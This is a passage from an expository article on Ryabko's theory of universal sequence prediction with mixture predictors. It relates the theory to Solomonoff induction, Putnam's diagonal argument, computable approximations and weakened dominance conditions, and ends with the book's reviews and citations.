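The proof resembles that of Theorem 4.1 but also assigns each source a "parent", a member of C that predicts it with vanishing loss. The greedy procedure covers the strings that the sources are likely to produce, but adds the parents to the mixture instead of the sources. On most strings, the parent's probability matches the source's up to a factor whose logarithm grows more slowly than n. As in the counterexample, part of the mixture's loss comes from finding a suitable member of C and part from that member's own imperfect forecasts. Here both parts vanish on average, so the total does too.

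This result is only asymptotic. The parents' losses can vanish arbitrarily slowly, and the proof gives no finite-step bound like the one in Theorem 4.1. It is an open question whether such a bound exists.

The mixture with vanishing regret also solves the middle case for finite-memory processes, but no predictor solves it for stationary processes. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) proved this impossibility result in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary…*, and it became Theorem 6.2 in the book.

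The proof again uses a hidden counter, but this one becomes less likely to restart as it climbs. From state j, the counter moves to j+1 with probability j²/(j+1)² and otherwise returns to 1. In state j, the process outputs the j-th symbol of a fixed sequence x. The counter returns to 1 after about 1.6 steps on average, so it has a stationary distribution, with probability π₁ ≈ 0.61 on state 1. The process is stationary if the counter starts from this distribution.

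Typical data from this process consist mostly of short beginnings of x and look nothing like x as a whole. Yet the process predicts x very well. The probability that the counter starts at 1 and then rises n times without a restart is

π₁ · (1/4) · (4/9) · (9/16) · … · n²/(n+1)² = π₁/(n+1)².

The numerators and denominators cancel, leaving a loss of at most 2 log(n+1) − log π₁ bits. For the first 1,000 symbols of any sequence, the loss is less than 21 bits.

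Every fixed sequence therefore has a stationary predictor with vanishing loss. A predictor that solved the middle case for stationary processes would need vanishing loss on every fixed sequence, which is impossible. Ryabko and Ryabko point out that the same construction rules out a solution under other measures of error, such as absolute or squared loss.

The proof uses hidden Markov chains, whose outputs depend on an unseen Markov chain, here with infinitely many states. The middle case does have a solution for hidden Markov chains with finitely many states. Ryabko had conjectured in 2010 that a solution also exists for countably many states, but this proof refuted the conjecture.

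### Should one enlarge the model set?

In the book, Ryabko concludes from these theorems that, in practice, the model set should be large enough to contain the source, even if the average loss can then no longer vanish. A model should be large enough to describe the data and small enough to learn. When these aims conflict, people usually keep the model small enough to learn, but in the 2019 paper Ryabko prefers to keep it large enough to describe the data. If a statistician understands only some aspects of a process, the model set should let the others be arbitrary sequences.

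The main argument for this is that some mixture over the enlarged set is then certain to attain the minimax value. In the counterexample, if we add the fixed sequences in S to the set of experts, some mixture over the enlarged set loses only 0.47 bits per step on them, as the coin does.

However, the guaranteed loss can be so high that the guarantee is useless. Suppose the source switches from time to time between finite-memory processes. If the memory can grow quickly enough from one segment to the next, a predictor has too little time to learn anything before the next switch, and binary data can be completely unpredictable. To get a useful guarantee, one has to restrict the switches, for example by requiring the processes to have a limiting average.

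Competing with a smaller set can also give a better guarantee. If nothing is known about a binary source, the enlarged set contains every measure and its minimax value is one bit per step, which the fair coin attains. The mixture over finite-memory processes also attains this value, because the fair coin is one of those processes, but it can also learn any pattern that a Markov chain can capture, such as alternating zeros and ones.

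A statistician who enlarges the model set must still find the prior, and Theorem 4.1 does not provide a way to find it. Ryabko replies that Bayesians are used to this task, and that the fair coin is a good choice for any part of the data that is completely unknown.

The counterexample is also weak evidence that regret minimization fails in practice. It uses experts designed to produce failure, so it shows that failure is possible but not how often it happens with the models people use. Mixtures have vanishing regret for finite, countable and finite-memory sets. Ryabko accepts that the advice does not apply where someone already knows an optimal predictor of another form. But there is no general test for whether mixtures over a given uncountable set can achieve vanishing regret, so the statistician may not know which situation applies to an unfamiliar set.

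## How does the theory relate to Solomonoff induction, and how was the book received?

Mixtures have vanishing regret against any countable set of predictors. The most ambitious such set contains every measure that a computer can calculate. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over this set in 1964, a method now called Solomonoff induction.

### A mixture over all computable measures

A measure is computable if some program can calculate the probability of any string to any desired accuracy. A program is a finite text, so there are only countably many computable measures, and a mixture ξ can give each computable measure μ a positive weight w_μ. If μ generates the data, the total loss of ξ over any number of steps is at most −log w_μ bits, by inequality (2.7).

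The usual weights are proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. No program may be the beginning of another, so these values sum to at most 1. The total loss on μ is then at most K(μ) bits. If the source has a 1,000-bit program, ξ loses at most 1,000 bits, even over a trillion symbols. Li and Teng (2026) recall in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that the squared forecast errors sum to at most ln 2 times the loss, or about 693 for this source. Because this sum is finite, the error at each step must go to zero, not just the average error.

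ξ even predicts every computable measure in total variation, as any mixture does for its own components. This does not contradict the theorem that no predictor can do so for all coins. Biases such as 0.3 and 1/√2 are computable, but almost all real numbers are not, and ξ fails the test for all but countably many coins. Under average loss it does much better. The mixture contains the coins with rational bias and the Markov chains with rational probabilities, so its average loss vanishes on every coin and every stationary process.

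### Solomonoff's set and arbitrary sets

| | Solomonoff's mixture | Ryabko's mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Sources covered | All computable measures | All measures in C, which can be any set |
| Weights | About 2^(−K(μ)), for a chosen programming language | No general recipe |
| Guarantee | Total loss of at most K(μ) bits | Loss at most about 8 log n bits above that of a given predictor |
| Computable? | No | Not in general |

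Ryabko does not require the measures to be computable, so his theorem covers every set of measures, but he has to leave open how to find the prior. Solomonoff's weights do have an explicit formula, although no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) for every μ.

The formula also depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages changes K(μ) by at most a constant, but a contrived language can make this constant arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that the probabilities the two mixtures give to the same string can be in any ratio. He also doubts the popular view that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Short programs get more weight, but the proof that the mixture is reliable uses only dominance, which holds for any positive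 weights. Ryabko's theory is consistent with his argument, since its theorems do not rely on simplicity.

The failure of Bayesian predictors in Theorem 4.6 cannot arise for Solomonoff's set, because the set is countable. The mixture ξ has bounded regret against every computable predictor on every source. It would succeed even in Ryabko's counterexample, where most of the experts are uncomputable. The coin-based predictor that competes with those experts is computable (for a bias such as 0.1), so ξ's loss is at most a fixed number of bits greater than that predictor's.

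Similarly, if any computable predictor attains the minimax value V(C) for a set C, so does ξ. In principle, Solomonoff's single mixture therefore works for every set that has a good computable predictor. Ryabko's theorems also cover the other sets, and they show where to look for a predictor tailored to C.

*Universal Time-Series Forecasting with Mixture Predictors* raises two reservations about Solomonoff's approach. First, the universal predictor ξ is not computable. Second, covering all computable measures is enough only if real-world probabilities are computable. If they are not, ξ may do no better than uniform guessing, by Lemma 2.1.

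### Putnam's argument

One can assume that forecasters are computable instead of assuming that the world is. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Suppose that every method people could use is a computable predictor. Then the regret of ξ against each of these methods is at most a constant on every sequence, including uncomputable ones, so ξ does well whenever any usable method does. Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly, arguing that it succeeds if any method can.

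In Ryabko's terms, this moves from the realizable to the non-realizable case, and it answers the reservation about the world's probabilities. However, ξ is not itself a usable method. Sterkenburg traces this objection to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that no computable method can detect every computable pattern.

The proof uses the sequence from Lemma 2.1 on which the given predictor does no better than uniform guessing. If the predictor is computable, so is this sequence, and another computable predictor then assigns the sequence probability 1 and has zero loss on it.

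Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, tried to avoid the difficulty by using a larger class. When a machine reads random bits and prints symbols as it goes, each string has some probability of being the beginning of the output. These probabilities define a measure if the machine almost surely prints forever. If the machine can stop printing after some string, the probabilities of that string's one-symbol extensions add up to less than the probability of the string itself, and the probabilities define only a semimeasure.

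A program can list all machines, but not exactly those that never get stuck. A mixture over all machines dominates every computable measure and is itself a semicomputable semimeasure. "Semicomputable" means that a program can approximate the probability of each string with estimates that rise toward the true value. Ryabko's book describes the Zvonkin-Levin measure, which dates from a 1970 paper by Alexander Zvonkin and Levin, as a mixture of computable measures. The rigorous version is this mixture of semicomputable semimeasures.

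Even so, the forecasts escape computation. A forecast is the ratio of two string probabilities, and when the estimates of both rise, the ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the forecasts from below:

1. Suppose that a program could. Feed the predictor 1s until the program shows that its forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is a computable sequence and the predictor learns all of those.
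2. Continue with a 0, and then return to feeding 1s until the forecast again exceeds 1/2. Repeat this forever.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor expects the wrong symbol infinitely often. This contradicts its success on every computable sequence.

A program can still produce estimates that converge to the right forecast, but they may move away from it before they settle. Someone who needs a forecast today has to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting forecasts are computable, and Putnam's argument applies to them. Admitting all predictors whose forecasts a program can approximate in this way does not help either, because the diagonal argument also applies to this larger class.

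Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method and that it is better to think hard about the assumptions built into each method. Ryabko's theory fits easily with this advice, because the statistician has to state the assumptions by choosing C. It also makes the book's loose description of the Zvonkin-Levin measure harmless. Sterkenburg argues that, once one gives up computability, the plain mixture over computable measures is the more natural choice.

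### Computable substitutes

Li and Teng ask whether a computable predictor can come close to ξ, because neural networks trained on varied sequences can be seen as approximations to such a mixture. They measure the quality of an approximation ρ by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from ξ on data drawn from ξ. If the divergence is at most η bits, the total squared error of ρ on a source μ is at most of the order of K(μ) + η·2^(K(μ)).

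The exponential factor is unavoidable. Suppose a string has probability one in a billion under ξ, and ρ matches ξ except after this string, when it assigns equal probabilities to all symbols for the next million steps. For binary data, this adds at most 0.001 bits to the divergence. But on a source that always begins with the string, ρ makes a million useless forecasts. The extra error, averaged over all sources by weight, is only of order η, so an approximation can be very accurate on average and still predict very badly on a rare source.

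Together with Putnam's argument, Li and Teng's bound implies that no computable predictor can stay within a fixed divergence of ξ forever. If one did, its total error would be finite on every computable source, including the sequence constructed to make it fail. A computable approximation can therefore be good only up to some finite length.

Another option is to compete with fewer predictors. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, chooses the primitive-recursive ones. These are programs in which the maximum number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts, so they always finish, though perhaps after an extremely long time. One can list all such programs and run any of them, which is impossible for the computable predictors as a whole.

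Leshem's predictor averages the forecasters on the list, using the exponential weights that are standard in prediction with expert advice. It adds them gradually, so that after a million steps it has to consult only about 1,400. The loss is the expected number of wrong guesses, and the regret against forecaster number e after N steps is at most

e(e+1)/2 + √N · [ ln((e+1)(e+2)) + 0.43 ].

For forecaster number 100, this is about 1.5% of the steps after a million and 0.1% after a hundred million.

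The diagonal argument also applies here and implies that the combined predictor cannot be primitive recursive, but this time the predictor is still computable. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive forecaster is wrong half the time in the long run, while the average loss of a combined predictor with a suitable ordering of the list tends to zero. For logarithmic loss, Leshem notes that a computable Bayesian mixture would give bounded regret against each forecaster. No computable method can come closer to Solomonoff's guarantee for this class, but many computable predictors lie outside it.

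### Weaker dominance

Solomonoff's guarantee rests on the fact that ξ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the source. In chapter 7 of the book, Ryabko lets this fraction shrink as the string grows. The chapter draws on *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, a paper that he wrote with Marcus Hutter. The condition is now

ρ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ cₙ · μ(x₁…xₙ),

where the coefficients cₙ can go to zero. The loss of ρ on μ is at most −log cₙ, so the average loss vanishes if (−log cₙ)/n → 0. In other words, cₙ must shrink more slowly than exponentially. Laplace's rule satisfies this for every coin with cₙ = 1/(n+1). Even cₙ = 2^(−√n) is enough, since it allows a loss of at most 100 bits in 10,000 steps.

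Dominance does not guarantee learning if the coefficients cₙ shrink exponentially. For example, uniform guessing over M symbols gives every string of length n the probability 1/Mⁿ, so it dominates every measure with cₙ = 1/Mⁿ but learns nothing.

These statements concern the expected loss. Under a slightly stronger condition on cₙ, the average divergence along the data also goes to zero with probability 1. Coefficients that shrink like a power of n meet this condition, and so do the coefficients cₙ = exp(−√n/log n).

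If cₙ goes to zero, accuracy at every step is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the data consist only of 1s, and ρ forecasts a 1 with certainty except at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. After n steps, the probability ρ assigns to the data has been halved at most log₂ n times, so ρ dominates the source with cₙ = 1/n. Its average loss goes to zero, but it never stops making forecasts of 1/2. Spacing the uncertain steps further apart makes cₙ shrink as slowly as one likes, but the errors still recur.

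Chapter 7 also considers averaging a good predictor with an arbitrary measure. Under average Kullback-Leibler loss this is safe, because equal weights add at most one bit of loss in total. It is also safe under total variation, because adding a measure cannot turn a positive probability into zero. Under some other losses, the added measure can make the predictor fail.

Suppose again that the data are all 1s, and that a predictor gives a 1 at step n the probability n/(n+1). Its error goes to zero, but its total loss after n steps grows slowly, as log(n+1) bits. Suppose this predictor is mixed equally with a measure that gives a 1 probability 1 at every step except 4, 16, 64 and so on, where it gives a 1 probability 1/2. This measure loses only about half as many bits, so nearly all the weight moves to it. At step 1,024, the original predictor gives a 1 the probability 0.999, but the mixture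 gives it 0.51. The mixture makes a similar error at every later power of 4.

Averaging the errors over time does not always help. If the loss is the average absolute difference between the forecast and true probabilities, rare large errors barely affect it. Suppose every outcome is a 1, and a predictor gives a 1 probability 1 except at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the probability is so small that the predictor's cumulative log loss stays above two bits per step. Its average absolute error still goes to zero. But a fair-coin predictor has a log loss of only one bit per step, so an equal mixture of the two soon behaves like the fair coin, with an average absolute error close to 1/2.

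Ryabko's constructions combine many measures, including many that predict a given source badly. They rely on each added measure increasing the mixture's loss relative to the others by only a fixed number of bits, so the proofs don't carry over to losses without this guarantee. The theorems might still hold for some of those losses, but proving them would need a different argument.

### Reviews and citations

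Few responses to the book are documented. B. L. S. Prakasa Rao reviewed it in 2022 for zbMATH, a database of reviews of mathematical publications. In the excerpt on Springer's page for the book, Prakasa Rao mentions the list of open problems and writes that the book should interest researchers who study sequential prediction.

Leshem cites one of the papers behind the book, *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, but not the book itself. Leshem uses the paper only as background, for its result that if any predictor works for a whole set of processes, some mixture does too. Sterkenburg's chapter cites neither the book nor the papers, and its main subject is computability, which Ryabko deliberately leaves aside.
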